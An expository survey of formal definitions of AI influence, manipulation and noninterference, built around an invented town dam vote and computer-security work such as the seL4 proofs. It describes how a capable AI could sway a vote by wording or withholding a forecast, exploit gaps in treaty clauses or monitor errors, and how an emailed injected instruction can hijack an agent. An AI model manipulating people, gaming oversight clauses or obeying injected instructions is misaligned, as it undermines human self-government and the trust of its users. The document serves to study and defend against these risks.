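# Formal and Causal Definitions of AI Influence, Manipulation and Non-Interference

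## What "not interfering" could mean

Researchers in several fields have tried to define, precisely enough to test, when an artificial intelligence (AI) influences people and when that influence is wrongful. Computer-security specialists wanted to keep secrets inside shared machines. Designers of recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees, wanted to stop these programs from shaping users' politics. Some AI safety researchers wanted an exact account of what separates a person or a community from its surroundings. The resulting definitions would also be relevant if an AI far more capable than any human institution promised to leave certain matters to people. That promise would be worth little unless both sides meant the same thing by it and people could find out when the AI broke it.

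A *protected domain* is the set of people, institutions and decisions that such an agreement reserves to human government. *Interference* is wrongful influence across its border, and nearly all the difficulty is in defining "wrongful".

The simplest clause would forbid every influence, but that would rule out contact with the AI, and perhaps having it as a neighbour at all. An AI that answers a question changes what the asker believes, one that buys steel changes the price that local builders pay, and one that does neither still changes the plans of neighbours who know it is there. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost any AI in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are useful for that reason. One of its examples is a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it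 never changed what pupils believe.

Forbidding only *bad* effects, though it looks more sensible, doesn't tell the parties which effects are bad. As Carroll and colleagues argue, any line between harmful, neutral and beneficial influence depends on values, and in realistic cases people will fight over it politically. If a message turns voters against a public project, supporters of the project will call the message harmful and opponents will call it useful information. A clause that forbids "harm" postpones that dispute until the first real case, when the town would have to argue with a party that is probably better at arguing.

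### The dam vote

A small invented example makes the alternatives easier to compare. A town votes on whether to build a dam, and an AI outside the town has a storm forecast. The AI can send the forecast in plain wording, send it in alarming wording, or stay silent. Both wordings are true. The share of residents who are alarmed is 20% after the plain wording, 60% after the alarming wording, and 50% after silence, because people who hear nothing have to guess. The dam gets votes from 30% of calm residents and 80% of alarmed residents.

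| What the AI does | Alarmed residents | Yes votes from the alarmed | Yes votes from the calm | Total for the dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 20% | 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% | 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% | 40% |
| Alarming wording | 60% | 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% | 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% | 60% |
| Silence | 50% | 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% | 0.50 × 0.30 = 15% | 55% |

If a simple majority decides, voters reject the dam when the AI gives them the plain forecast, and approve it when the AI gives the alarming forecast or says nothing. So an AI that would profit from the dam can get it built just by withholding the forecast.

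### Four readings of "interfere"

The literature contains at least four ideas of what interference is, and the AI's options in the dam vote come out differently on each.

On the *border reading*, the AI interferes when something crosses a line that it ought not to cross. Andrew Critch develops this idea in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an essay in a series on AI safety. He takes a boundary to be what separates the inside of a living system from the outside, such as a cell membrane or a national border. Some features of the boundary serve as the system's perceptions, and he measures how much information gets in by any other route. He doesn't object to every crossing. Two single-celled paramecia may open up to exchange DNA, and the exchange violates neither of them if each opens through its own decision process. In the dam vote, residents hear the radio forecast whichever wording the AI picks, so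 the information arrives through their perceptions and the border reading gives little reason to treat the two wordings differently. Altering the count inside the voting machines would clearly breach a boundary. Two families of definitions start from this idea: noninterference, a computer-security property concerning what one party's actions let another party observe, and the measures of information barriers around persons and communities.

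On the *gain reading*, which underlies causal analyses of an AI's incentives, interference depends on whether influencing people helps the AI raise its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a recommender system scored on clicks. A more emotional user may click more predictably, so the system could raise its score by showing posts that stir strong feelings, using the user's opinions as a means to that end. In the town example, residents' alarm is useful to the AI if its score rises when the dam is built, but the same alarming message would not count as interference if the score depends only on the forecast's accuracy. Everitt and colleagues state that their concept excludes side effects, meaning changes that the AI's actions produce but its objective does not reward. This is a fairly serious gap if the aim is to protect the vote, because an AI can frighten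 residents just as much by accident.

On the *means reading*, the fault lies in how the AI influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes the usual distinction between rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence, and harmful manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Manipulation can rely entirely on true statements, as when someone in an example from Carroll and colleagues keeps a friend off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes influence that works through framing, order of presentation and emotional weight, without false statements, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that emotional framing can shift a judgment without addressing the merits of the argument. The alarming forecast seems to fit these descriptions. But Carroll and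 colleagues also mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which persuade through fear and add no new information, yet do not clearly strike people as manipulative. Similarly, fear may improve a town's judgment if a bad storm really is coming. Definitions of manipulation try to settle such cases by combining incentives, intent, covertness and harm in various ways.

The *power reading* concerns whether people can still decide. Coercion shows how it differs from the means reading. Carroll and colleagues adopt an account of coercion in which the coercer leaves the victim only one acceptable option, which the victim then rationally chooses. An AI that threatened to cut the town's electricity unless voters approved the dam would leave them nothing to decide, even though it would not bypass anyone's reason.

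People can also lose power without being threatened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority after losing their effective influence. *Situating Vulnerability* describes a slower process in which many small acts of delegation add up to a transfer of agency. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues more narrowly that a user who keeps the final say over whether to use something an AI has made does not thereby control what it does. In the dam vote, people vote freely and their votes are counted honestly, but whoever picks the message determines the result. This might not matter much if it happened once, but if the AI did the same at every vote for twenty years, it would be odd to keep calling the town self-governing. Measures of people's power to act are attempts to quantify this loss.

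### Causal models

All four readings need some account of what it is for the AI to affect a vote. Most formal work uses a *structural causal model*. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, such a model has four parts:

- the variables that the model explains;
- background variables, which stand for everything that the model leaves out;
- one function for each explained variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its own background variable;
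- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

In these models, no variable may cause itself, either directly or through other variables. Only the background variables are random, and their values determine the values of all the others. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists topics that AI safety researchers have used such models to study, including deception, manipulation, and political polarisation by recommender systems.

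*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues of the Causal Incentives Working Group, uses a garden lawn as a simple example. It rains with a probability of 30%, and the sprinkler runs whenever it does not rain. The grass turns green if and only if it rains or the sprinkler runs.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the variable's function with a constant. If we force the sprinkler off, the grass is green with a probability of 30%, because only rain can now water it.

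A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in one particular case had one thing been different. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the grass is green, and we want to know whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. Because the sprinkler is on, we can infer that it did not rain, so the probability of rain drops from 30% to zero. If we keep the weather dry and switch the sprinkler off, the grass is not green.

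A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does based on what it observes. For example, Mr Jones looks at the sky and turns on the sprinkler if the weather is dry. A *baseline* is the alternative course of events with which we compare an influence. On a dry day, the sprinkler makes the lawn wet compared with a baseline where nobody waters it, but makes no difference compared with one where Mr Jones uses a watering can. In the dam vote, the alarming wording adds 20 points compared with the plain wording, but only 5 compared with saying nothing.

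Interventions matter because observation alone is not enough to establish what a message causes. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* states that a probability distribution alone does not determine the consequences of actions. For example, if the AI sent its alarming wording only when black clouds stood over the town, residents would be more alarmed on those days even if the wording had no effect. The 20%, 60% and 50% in the dam vote therefore describe the results of interventions, in which someone sets the message by hand under the same sky.

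Counterfactuals require still more, as the dam vote shows. One model gives each resident a fixed level of nerve, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The resident is alarmed if that number is below 0.2 after the plain wording, 0.6 after the alarming wording, or 0.5 after silence. This reproduces the three percentages. It also implies that one third (0.2 ÷ 0.6) of the residents alarmed by the alarming wording would have been alarmed by the plain wording anyway, while two thirds owe their alarm to the choice of words. A second model uses the same thresholds but gives each resident a separate number for each message, all drawn independently. The percentages stay the same, but now only one fifth of those alarmed residents would have been alarmed by the plain wording, and four fifths owe their alarm to the choice of words. No experiment that sends each resident one message can distinguish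 the two models. Hammond and colleagues concede that the exact functions such models need are often hard to determine in practice. The town could therefore test, at least in principle, a clause about the *share* of residents whom a wording alarms, but it may not be able to test a clause about whether the AI changed a given resident's mind.

### Influence in bits

Some definitions measure influence as a flow of information, using quantities that go back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The basic one is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable before one learns its value:

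$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin with two heads has none. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) uses the example of an urn of marbles in four colours. A draw has 2 bits of entropy if the colours are equally likely, but 1.75 bits if their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, because the colour is then easier to guess.

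*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where the last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains after one learns Y. Pinkard and Waller illustrate it with a black-and-white photograph of a coloured object. If all the star-shaped objects are blue, then a photograph of a star settles the colour. If shape and colour are independent, the photograph is no help, and the mutual information is zero.

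In the dam vote, a limit of 0.03 bits on the information the wording shares with each resident's vote would permit almost complete control of the outcome. If the AI chooses between the two wordings by tossing a fair coin, a resident votes yes half the time on average, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the wording is known, the probability of a yes is either 40% or 60%, which leaves 0.97 bits. The wording and one resident's vote therefore share only about 0.03 bits. But if ten thousand residents decide independently, the majority almost always goes against the dam after the plain wording and for it after the alarming one, so the wording shares almost the whole bit with the *result*.

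*Conditional mutual information*, written I(X;Y | Z), is the information X and Y provide about each other once Z is known. In the dam vote, the message works only through alarm, so if we already know whether a resident is alarmed, the wording provides zero bits of further information about the vote. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) gives an example with two variables and their parity, which is equivalent to tossing two fair coins and noting whether they match. The coins share no information, but someone who knows whether they match can work out one coin from the other, which is a full bit of information. Anyone who drafts a limit in these terms therefore has to choose what to condition on as carefully as the number of bits. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it shows that two things are related without showing which of them, if either, affected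 the other. Finding that out still requires interventions.

### Tests for a definition

Four tests apply to any candidate term of an agreement. One is exactness, meaning that two people who apply the definition to the same facts should reach the same answer. Mathematical notation does not guarantee this. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries where the participants, all specialists, turned out to be mentally translating each other's words into different formalisms. Causal models have the same weakness when their variables have to be matched to things in the world. In the discussion below *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, one commenter holds that causal claims become objective once everybody agrees how to measure and set each variable. Another replies with the example of a sprinkler whose sensor should respond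 to a violet cube but ignores one that a person would have called violet. The word "alarmed" has the same problem. The town might measure alarm by survey and the AI by heart rate, and each could honestly report a different percentage.

A definition must also separate acceptable contact, such as a plain forecast that the town asked for, from unacceptable contact, such as altering the voting machines. Carroll and colleagues discuss proposals that count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether harmful or not. Those proposals are cautious, but under them the maths program also counts as manipulation.

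A *checkable term* is a clause whose breach the weaker party could detect with evidence that it can get and trust. Carroll and colleagues report that outside researchers could rarely examine the recommender systems of large platforms, whose owners had reason to fear the findings, and that even with full access to a model there was, in 2023, no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation. Asking people whether they were manipulated is also unreliable, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes. A precise definition does not help much with checking. The variables in Critch's definition describe the complete state of the world, which no town can record, although he hopes that boundaries can play a special role in bargaining because different parties can verify what they mean. In the dam vote, the town could run a more modest check if every message from the AI passed through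 an office that the town controlled. The office could send different wordings to residents chosen at random and compare the results.

Finally, the definition has to hold against a party that looks for gaps. Carroll and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. A very capable AI under a treaty may be the hardest case anyone has proposed, because it can search the permitted actions for those that still achieve its goal. In the dam vote, such an action is easy to find. If the alarming wording is forbidden, the AI can stay silent and still get its dam with 55% of the vote.

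## Noninterference in computer security

The oldest of these definitions comes from computer security. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined one group of users as noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group observes.

Earlier security rules mostly stated who may read or write which file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes two problems with such rules. The rules specify a mechanism, so they give no guidance when that mechanism proves inadequate, and it is easy to build obviously insecure systems that follow them exactly. Noninterference specifies only the result and leaves engineers to find the mechanism. This would matter in an agreement with a very capable AI, because a ban on writing to the town's files leaves the AI free to look for every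 other way of affecting them.

### The definition

In Rushby's version, a machine starts in a state s₀. When a user gives a command, the machine returns an output and moves to a new state, both of which depend only on the current state and the command. Every command belongs to some group of users. The machine reaches state run(s₀, α) after a sequence of commands α, and output(s, a) is its output for command a in state s.

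Suppose there are two groups: outsiders, whose influence the rule forbids, and insiders, whom the rule protects. The *purge* of a sequence is what remains after we delete every outsider command and keep the insider commands in order. The outsiders are noninterfering with the insiders if

$$\text{output}(\text{run}(s_0,\alpha),\,a) = \text{output}(\text{run}(s_0,\text{purge}(\alpha)),\,a)$$

for every sequence α and every insider command a. In other words, we let everybody give commands, and then an insider gives one more and reads the answer. We then restart the machine and repeat all this without the outsiders' commands, and the insider must get the same answer. Rushby treats the final command as an experiment by which the insider tries to learn something about the commands before it. The machine is secure if no such experiment can detect the outsiders.

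Suppose a town clerk and an AI share a computer that stores numbers. The clerk stores 5, the AI stores 9, and the clerk asks for the stored number. The purged sequence has only the clerk's two commands.

| Machine | Clerk's answer with the AI's command | Clerk's answer without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk and AI have separate memory cells | 5 | 5 | passes |
| Clerk and AI share one memory cell | 9 | 5 | fails |

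One successful comparison doesn't show that a machine is secure. If the AI had stored 5 instead of 9, the clerk would have got 5 from the shared cell in both runs, so the definition covers every sequence. The machine with separate cells passes for all of them because nothing the AI stores reaches the clerk's cell.

Breaches can also be less direct. Suppose the cells are separate but take their space from the same disk, and the AI fills the disk. The next time the clerk tries to store a number, the clerk gets a "disk full" error. This is a breach because the clerk could have stored the number if the AI had issued no commands. It is a breach even though no data passed from the AI to the clerk and the AI broke no rule about who may write to the clerk's cell. Security specialists call this kind of route, one not built for communication, a *covert channel*.

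### Secrecy and integrity

The same formula can protect secrecy or integrity, depending on whose commands we purge. For secrecy, we purge the commands of users who hold secrets. If a general's commands make no difference to what a visitor observes, the visitor learns nothing about them. For integrity, we purge the commands of users we do not trust, so that they cannot affect the people or programs we want to protect. Kenneth Biba worked out in the 1970s that rules for integrity can mirror those for secrecy. Information may flow from public users to users who hold secrets but not back, and under an integrity rule the same restriction applies between trusted users and untrusted ones.

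Protecting a human domain is an integrity problem in which the AI is the untrusted source. The town could let the AI read all its records, public and private, without breaching this rule. The town may have other reasons to keep some records private, but the AI cannot use knowledge of the voters to sway a vote if none of its actions can affect them.

### Proving it one step at a time

The definition covers command sequences of any length, so nobody can test them all. A machine with ten commands has ten billion sequences of length ten alone. In a second paper, published in 1984, Goguen and Meseguer introduced *unwinding*, which replaces claims about whole sequences with claims about single commands.

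Rushby's version begins by specifying which states of the machine look alike to the insiders. On the machine with separate cells, two states look alike to the clerk if the clerk's cell holds the same number in both. The machine then has to meet three conditions:

- **Output consistency:** if two states look alike to the insiders, any insider command returns the same output in both.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look alike to the insiders, they still look alike after the same command in each.
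- **Local respect:** an outsider command leaves the machine in a state that looks the same to the insiders as the one before.

These conditions are enough because they keep the full run and the purged run looking alike to the insiders. Both runs start from the same state. When an outsider gives a command, only the full run takes a step, and by local respect its state still looks the same to the insiders. When an insider gives a command, both runs take a step, and by step consistency their states still look alike. The final states therefore look alike after any number of commands, so by output consistency the insider gets the same answer from both.

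The shared cell violates one of the three conditions however we choose which states look alike to the clerk. If states with different numbers in the cell look different, the AI violates local respect when it stores 9. If they look alike, output consistency fails because the clerk gets 5 in one state and 9 in another. Rushby shows that, for rules of this kind, every secure machine satisfies all three conditions. Rules that let information pass only through an approved intermediary need a different definition.

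### The seL4 proof

The best-known application of noninterference to real software is to seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that divides memory and processor time among programs and passes messages between them. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented what was to their knowledge the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose microkernel. Earlier proofs had covered hand-written models of kernels, so the code itself could still contain mistakes.

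The threat model assumes that every program running on the kernel is malicious, that all of them work together, and that they have full information about the code and configuration of the entire system. They lack only the contents of the other *partitions*, the sealed compartments in which programs run. A cautious defender should assume something close to this about a superintelligence.

Murray and colleagues proved a variant of noninterference called *nonleakage*, which doesn't use a purge. It compares two states of the machine that agree about the scheduler (the part that decides whose turn it is), one chosen partition, and every partition allowed to send it information, but may differ in everything else. Nonleakage requires the chosen partition to have the same contents in both cases after any number of steps. Its programs therefore can't detect what is in the partitions forbidden to send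 it information, although they may detect that those partitions have taken their turns. Murray and colleagues saw no point in hiding the turns, because the kernel assigns them by a fixed timetable. They proved nonleakage with an unwinding condition that covers one step at a time.

The kernel has 8,830 lines of C code, and the information-flow proof has 27,756 lines. The project took 21 months and about 51 person-months of work. About 23 person-months went into making the kernel's specification more definite, because where it left open a choice that programs could observe, the code might have based that choice on a secret. The team also relied on about 25 person-years of earlier work proving that the C code does what the specification describes.

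Murray and colleagues found several channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. If a program gives up its reference, whether the kernel then deletes the object depends on whether a program in another partition still holds one, so information leaks between partitions. The team kept a spare copy of every such reference where no program can reach it, so that no program ever gives up the last one. The connections between partitions therefore have to stay fixed, because closing a one-way connection would send a signal in both directions.

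In proving the theorem, Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. They also assumed that devices could not write directly to memory and that the kernel ignored every hardware interrupt except the clock's.

Murray and colleagues also left out timing channels. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One program can fill the cache with its own data, which makes the next program run more slowly. The delay can carry a message even though neither program touches the other's memory. They argued that engineers could not fully prevent such channels on modern commodity hardware and could only reduce how much information the channels carry.

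### How the proof stands in 2026

The original proof was for 32-bit Arm processors, and *seL4* teams have since extended it to other designs. *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* announced the result for RISC-V, an open processor design, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reported that the company Proofcraft had done the same for 64-bit Arm. In a talk, Barry (2026) of Proofcraft explained that the 64-bit version needed new proof techniques because some data now sits in physical registers whose contents may survive a switch from one program to another. The proof therefore has to show that the next program cannot learn anything from those contents.

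According to seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, users no longer have to trust the compiler on supported processors, because an automatic tool now checks its output. The proofs still rely on assumptions about hardware, start-up code and assembly code. seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* says that no verified version takes into account the hardware that translates memory addresses for devices. The 2013 proof was for a single processor, and seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proofs for a multi-core design to be finished in the third quarter of 2028.

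Faults have been found in parts of seL4 that the proofs assume to be correct. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* describes a bug that let a program crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance for memory no longer in use. The bug also affected verified versions, because the proofs assume that this maintenance works correctly. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code outside the proofs' scope and, as seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports, fixed several issues that the AI company Anthropic had found. These faults do not refute the theorem, but an adversary would also look for faults in what the proofs assume or leave out.

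Progress on timing channels has been slower. In *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, Sison, Buckley and colleagues found that established theories of information flow were not sufficient, because a proof has to separate legal open flows from illegal hidden ones. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes two remedies: give each program its own part of the cache, or clear the shared parts and then wait a fixed time before the next program starts. Many common processors have no command to clear some of these parts. An experimental RISC-V processor now has the missing features, and Sison's group is working on a proof for seL4 that relies on them. To set the waiting time, engineers have to know how long the kernel can take in the worst case. Sillitoe's *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026) reports that a 2011 analysis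 of this had become unusable by about 2017, partly for lack of reliable data on the processors. Sillitoe is rebuilding it for RISC-V.

The seL4 work includes a separate proof of integrity, which Murray and colleagues used in their own proof. It shows that a program can change only what it has permission to change. This is narrower than noninterference used for integrity. Suppose the AI pins a forecast to its own notice board and the clerk walks over to read it. The AI has changed nothing that belongs to the clerk, so it has followed the narrower rule. But what the clerk observes now depends on what the AI did, which violates noninterference. An agreement that required "integrity" without specifying which definition applied could protect the town's records but leave its voters open to influence.

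### Why one record is not enough

Suppose an inspector has the complete log of one run, in which the clerk stored 5, the AI stored 9, and the clerk asked for the number and got 9. The machine with the shared cell produces this log, but so does a faulty machine that always answers 9. The faulty machine satisfies noninterference, because the clerk gets 9 with or without the AI. So the inspector cannot tell from the log alone whether the AI interfered, and needs a second run without the AI's command.

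Many other security rules are easier to check. A machine breaks the rule "never print the clerk's password" if it prints the password in even one run. Computer scientists call such a rule a *trace property*, where a trace is the record of one run. Formally, a trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a machine satisfies it if all its runs belong to that set.

Noninterference is a *hyperproperty*, a term that Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined in 2008 for properties of the whole set of runs that a system can produce. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the system's complete set of runs is one of those sets. Two runs can be enough to prove that a system violates noninterference, but if runs can be arbitrarily long, no finite number of matching pairs proves that it complies. This is why the seL4 team needed a proof rather than many tests.

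The narrower integrity rule is easier to check because an inspector can compare the clerk's memory before and after each of the AI's turns, and a forbidden change shows up in a single run. To check noninterference in a machine, an inspector can reset it and replay the commands. Nobody can reset a town to the morning before a broadcast, which seriously hampers enforcement of a noninterference clause there.

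### Noninterference in the dam vote

To apply the definition to the dam vote, we can treat the whole town as the machine. The AI's commands are its two possible broadcasts, the residents' command is a request for the result, and the output is the share of votes for the dam. Purging the AI's broadcast leaves silence, which gives a share of 55%. Both broadcasts change that share, so both breach noninterference. Any forecast that changes even one vote is also a breach, however accurate it is. This would be true even if the town had asked for the forecast, because the purge removes only the AI's answer and leaves the town's question in place.

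Whether a forecast is a breach depends on what we count as an output. If the residents learn only which side won, the alarming forecast is no longer a breach, since the dam also wins after silence. The plain forecast still is one, because it makes the dam lose. If the dam needed two thirds of the vote, it would lose in all three cases and neither forecast would be a breach. If outputs include everything that residents hear, the broadcast is a breach before anyone votes. Drafters who want to protect the town's judgment should probably count everything residents hear, because counting only the winner forbids the plain forecast and permits the alarming one.

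An AI that stays silent never violates noninterference, whichever output we choose, even if its silence causes the dam to be built. Noninterference compares what happens with what would have happened if the AI had given no commands, and treats the second case as harmless by definition. Withholding a forecast the town needs therefore does not count as interference under this definition.

The AI may also have acted before the comparison starts. If it wrote the town's vote-counting program last year, that program is part of the starting state, and purging this year's commands leaves it in place. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* found a related difficulty in the theory and concluded that such models have to treat programs themselves as inputs to the system. The seL4 proof has a similar limit, since it applies only after an initial program with complete authority has set up the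 partitions and removed itself. An agreement would therefore have to specify what happens to everything the AI built or taught before the agreement took effect.

### Machines and neighbours

Despite these problems, the strictness of noninterference helps a weaker party. Nobody has to decide whether an influence was harmful, deliberate or manipulative, so a stronger party cannot get around the rule by arguing over what those words mean. The rule also covers routes of influence that its drafters never thought of, as the full disk and the deleted objects show. And because it permits no influence, an AI cannot search the permitted influences for one that serves its purpose. The protection is complete within the model of the system but does not extend beyond it.

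Such a model is feasible for a computer. A lecture on the 1982 paper, Purdue University's *Noninterference*, lists four stages in defining security: determine what a community needs, express this as a formal requirement, model the community's system, and verify that the system meets the requirement. The seL4 team could model its kernel because people had designed it, knew all its commands and could change the ones that caused trouble. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a neighbour can affect a town, and a town doesn't always react in the same way. If the vote with the AI silent would be 55% on one day and 54% on another, a difference between two runs would not prove that the AI caused it, and the definition would have to compare the probabilities of results instead of single results.

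The larger obstacle, which any ban on all influence faces, is that neighbours usually want some contact. Murray and colleagues could forbid awkward features of the kernel with little loss, because programs in separate partitions can do without them. A town that cut every channel to the AI would also lose its storm warnings. Noninterference therefore seems best suited to the parts of a protected domain that need nothing from the AI, such as the computers that count the votes or hold the electoral roll. For these, "no AI command may change any answer" is a reasonable clause, and engineers know roughly how to prove it. Elsewhere in the town, some channels have to stay open, and the agreement would have to specify which ones and how much may pass through them.

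## Permitted channels and small leaks

Strict noninterference forbids even a login screen. When the screen rejects a PIN, the person who typed it learns one number that isn't the owner's PIN, so the owner's secret has affected what a stranger observes. Security researchers have relaxed the definition in two ways. One allows information to pass only through specified channels. The other allows a leak if it is small enough, measured in bits. A town that wants storm warnings from an AI could try either approach.

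### A gate for messages

Suppose the town sets up a message office. The AI may write to the office, and the office may post notices for residents, but the AI may not contact residents directly. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this arrangement, because it must either bar the AI from influencing residents, which makes every notice based on the AI's forecast a breach, or allow that influence, which also lets the AI write to residents directly.

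Researchers developed *intransitive noninterference* for such cases. It is called intransitive because letting the AI influence the office, and the office influence residents, does not let the AI influence residents directly. Rushby's 1992 paper also covers these rules, using the same formula as before but a different purge.

The new purge keeps every command from residents and from the office, but keeps an AI command only if the office acts later in the sequence. Suppose the AI sends a forecast, the office posts a notice, the AI sends a second forecast, and a resident reads the notice board. The purge keeps the first forecast, because the notice may have included information from it, and deletes the second. The resident must read the same thing with or without the second forecast.

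In an agreement, the rule might be: "Nothing the AI does may make a difference to what residents observe, except through the message office."

The definition doesn't limit what the office passes on. An office that forwards every message unread satisfies it, and in the dam vote would deliver the alarming wording along with the 60%. Devices that encrypt traffic for a public network have a similar problem. The text must go through the encryption unit, but the addresses must bypass it so that the network can deliver the messages. A malicious program can hide text in the addresses, so the bypass needs its own check.

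### Release and acceptance

Another approach puts labels on data. A confidentiality label records who may learn the data, and an integrity label records how far to trust it. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result is as secret as the most secret piece and only as trustworthy as the least trusted one. Labels therefore only get stricter, unless somebody approves an exception. *Declassification* releases secret data, and *endorsement* allows untrusted data to be treated as trusted.

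A forecast sent to the town might go through both a release rule and an acceptance rule. The release rule would be "the AI's operator must approve any use of its private data in a message". The acceptance rule would be "no notice, record or count may depend on a message from the AI until a town officer has accepted it". The release rule gives the town little protection, because whoever controls the release can also withhold the forecast, and without a forecast the dam gets 55% of the vote. It would help the town more if it covered town records that the AI wants to see. The acceptance rule doesn't prevent withholding either, unless the agreement also requires the AI to file a forecast every day in a fixed form, so that people notice when one is missing.

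The town has to run the acceptance gate, since an AI that ran it would be approving its own messages. It is less clear whether the town should use people or a language model to check the messages. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn that asking people to approve an AI's actions can tire them and leave them open to manipulation. A language model would not get tired, but Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that attackers can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong. A very capable AI would presumably be good at finding those cases.

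*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a compromise for assistants that hold private records. A program outside the assistant's conversation intercepts everything the assistant tries to write or share. A language model still judges whether the text reveals a protected record, but it sees only the record and the text, not the conversation, where somebody may have argued for the release. In the paper's tests, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best rival defence. A town could copy this by having its officer judge each forecast without hearing the AI's arguments for it.

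The gate can also limit the form of what it accepts. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe a program that reads an untrusted email, sorts it into one of a few fixed categories, and endorses only the category. The email's writer can steer the choice among n categories, which conveys at most log₂ n bits, but cannot insert any text. If the town's office accepted only "low", "moderate" or "severe" as a storm forecast, the AI could convey at most 1.58 bits per forecast and could not add alarming language.

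### Counting the leak

*Quantitative information flow* measures a leak by how much an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret. A four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits of uncertainty if all ten thousand numbers are equally likely. One guess at a login screen reveals about 0.0015 bits on average. The measure reflects the risk quite well in this case, because a thief needs nearly all 13.3 bits and has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN if the screen locks after three guesses.

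It fits the dam vote badly. The choice of wording reverses the overall result, but if the AI again tosses a coin between the two wordings, the wording and one resident's vote share only 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits. That is about 3% of the information needed to predict that vote with certainty.

A tighter cap would not help much, because near an even split the number of bits is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. If the two wordings produced vote shares of 49.5% and 50.5%, the wording would share only about 0.00007 bits with each vote. In a city of a million people who decide independently, the wording would still determine the result almost every time.

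The drafters could cap the number of bits in the AI's message instead of the message's effect on each resident. A free choice between two equally likely wordings takes one bit, so a one-bit cap would still let the AI decide the vote, while a lower cap would rule out that free choice. The one-bit cap would also stop the AI from sending the town a novel, which contains millions of bits but might not change a single vote. The number of bits reflects how many different messages the AI could have sent, and has little to do with their effect on people.

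The figure also depends on how often the AI sends each wording. If the AI always sends the alarming one, its choice shares zero bits with the vote, because a choice that never varies carries no information, even though the dam gets its 60% every time. *Channel capacity* avoids this problem because it is the largest value that any pattern of use could produce. In the dam vote it is 0.029 bits, whatever the AI does.

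Drafters would have to choose a measure as well as a limit. Min-entropy leakage, a common alternative in security, is based on the chance of guessing correctly in one try. Knowing the wording raises the chance of guessing a resident's vote from 50% to 60%, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits. This is nine times the earlier figure for the same facts.

A cap in bits may still be useful against hidden instructions. If the AI had left a program in the town's computers, sending it 1,000 bytes of new code through the three-category forecast would take almost fourteen years at one forecast a day.

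### Guarantees for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to AI *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. Here, unlike in the town, the AI is the party that needs protection. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, and the agent may obey it. Security specialists call this attack *prompt injection*. Most of the defences below are tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants such instructions in the material an agent reads during ordinary tasks.

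FIDES, a system designed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels everything an agent reads and checks the labels before any tool takes a consequential action. For example, once the agent has read an untrusted email, it may no longer send mail to outside addresses. To keep the agent useful, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. If the plan depends on the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed format. This two-model design follows one by the programmer Simon Willison.

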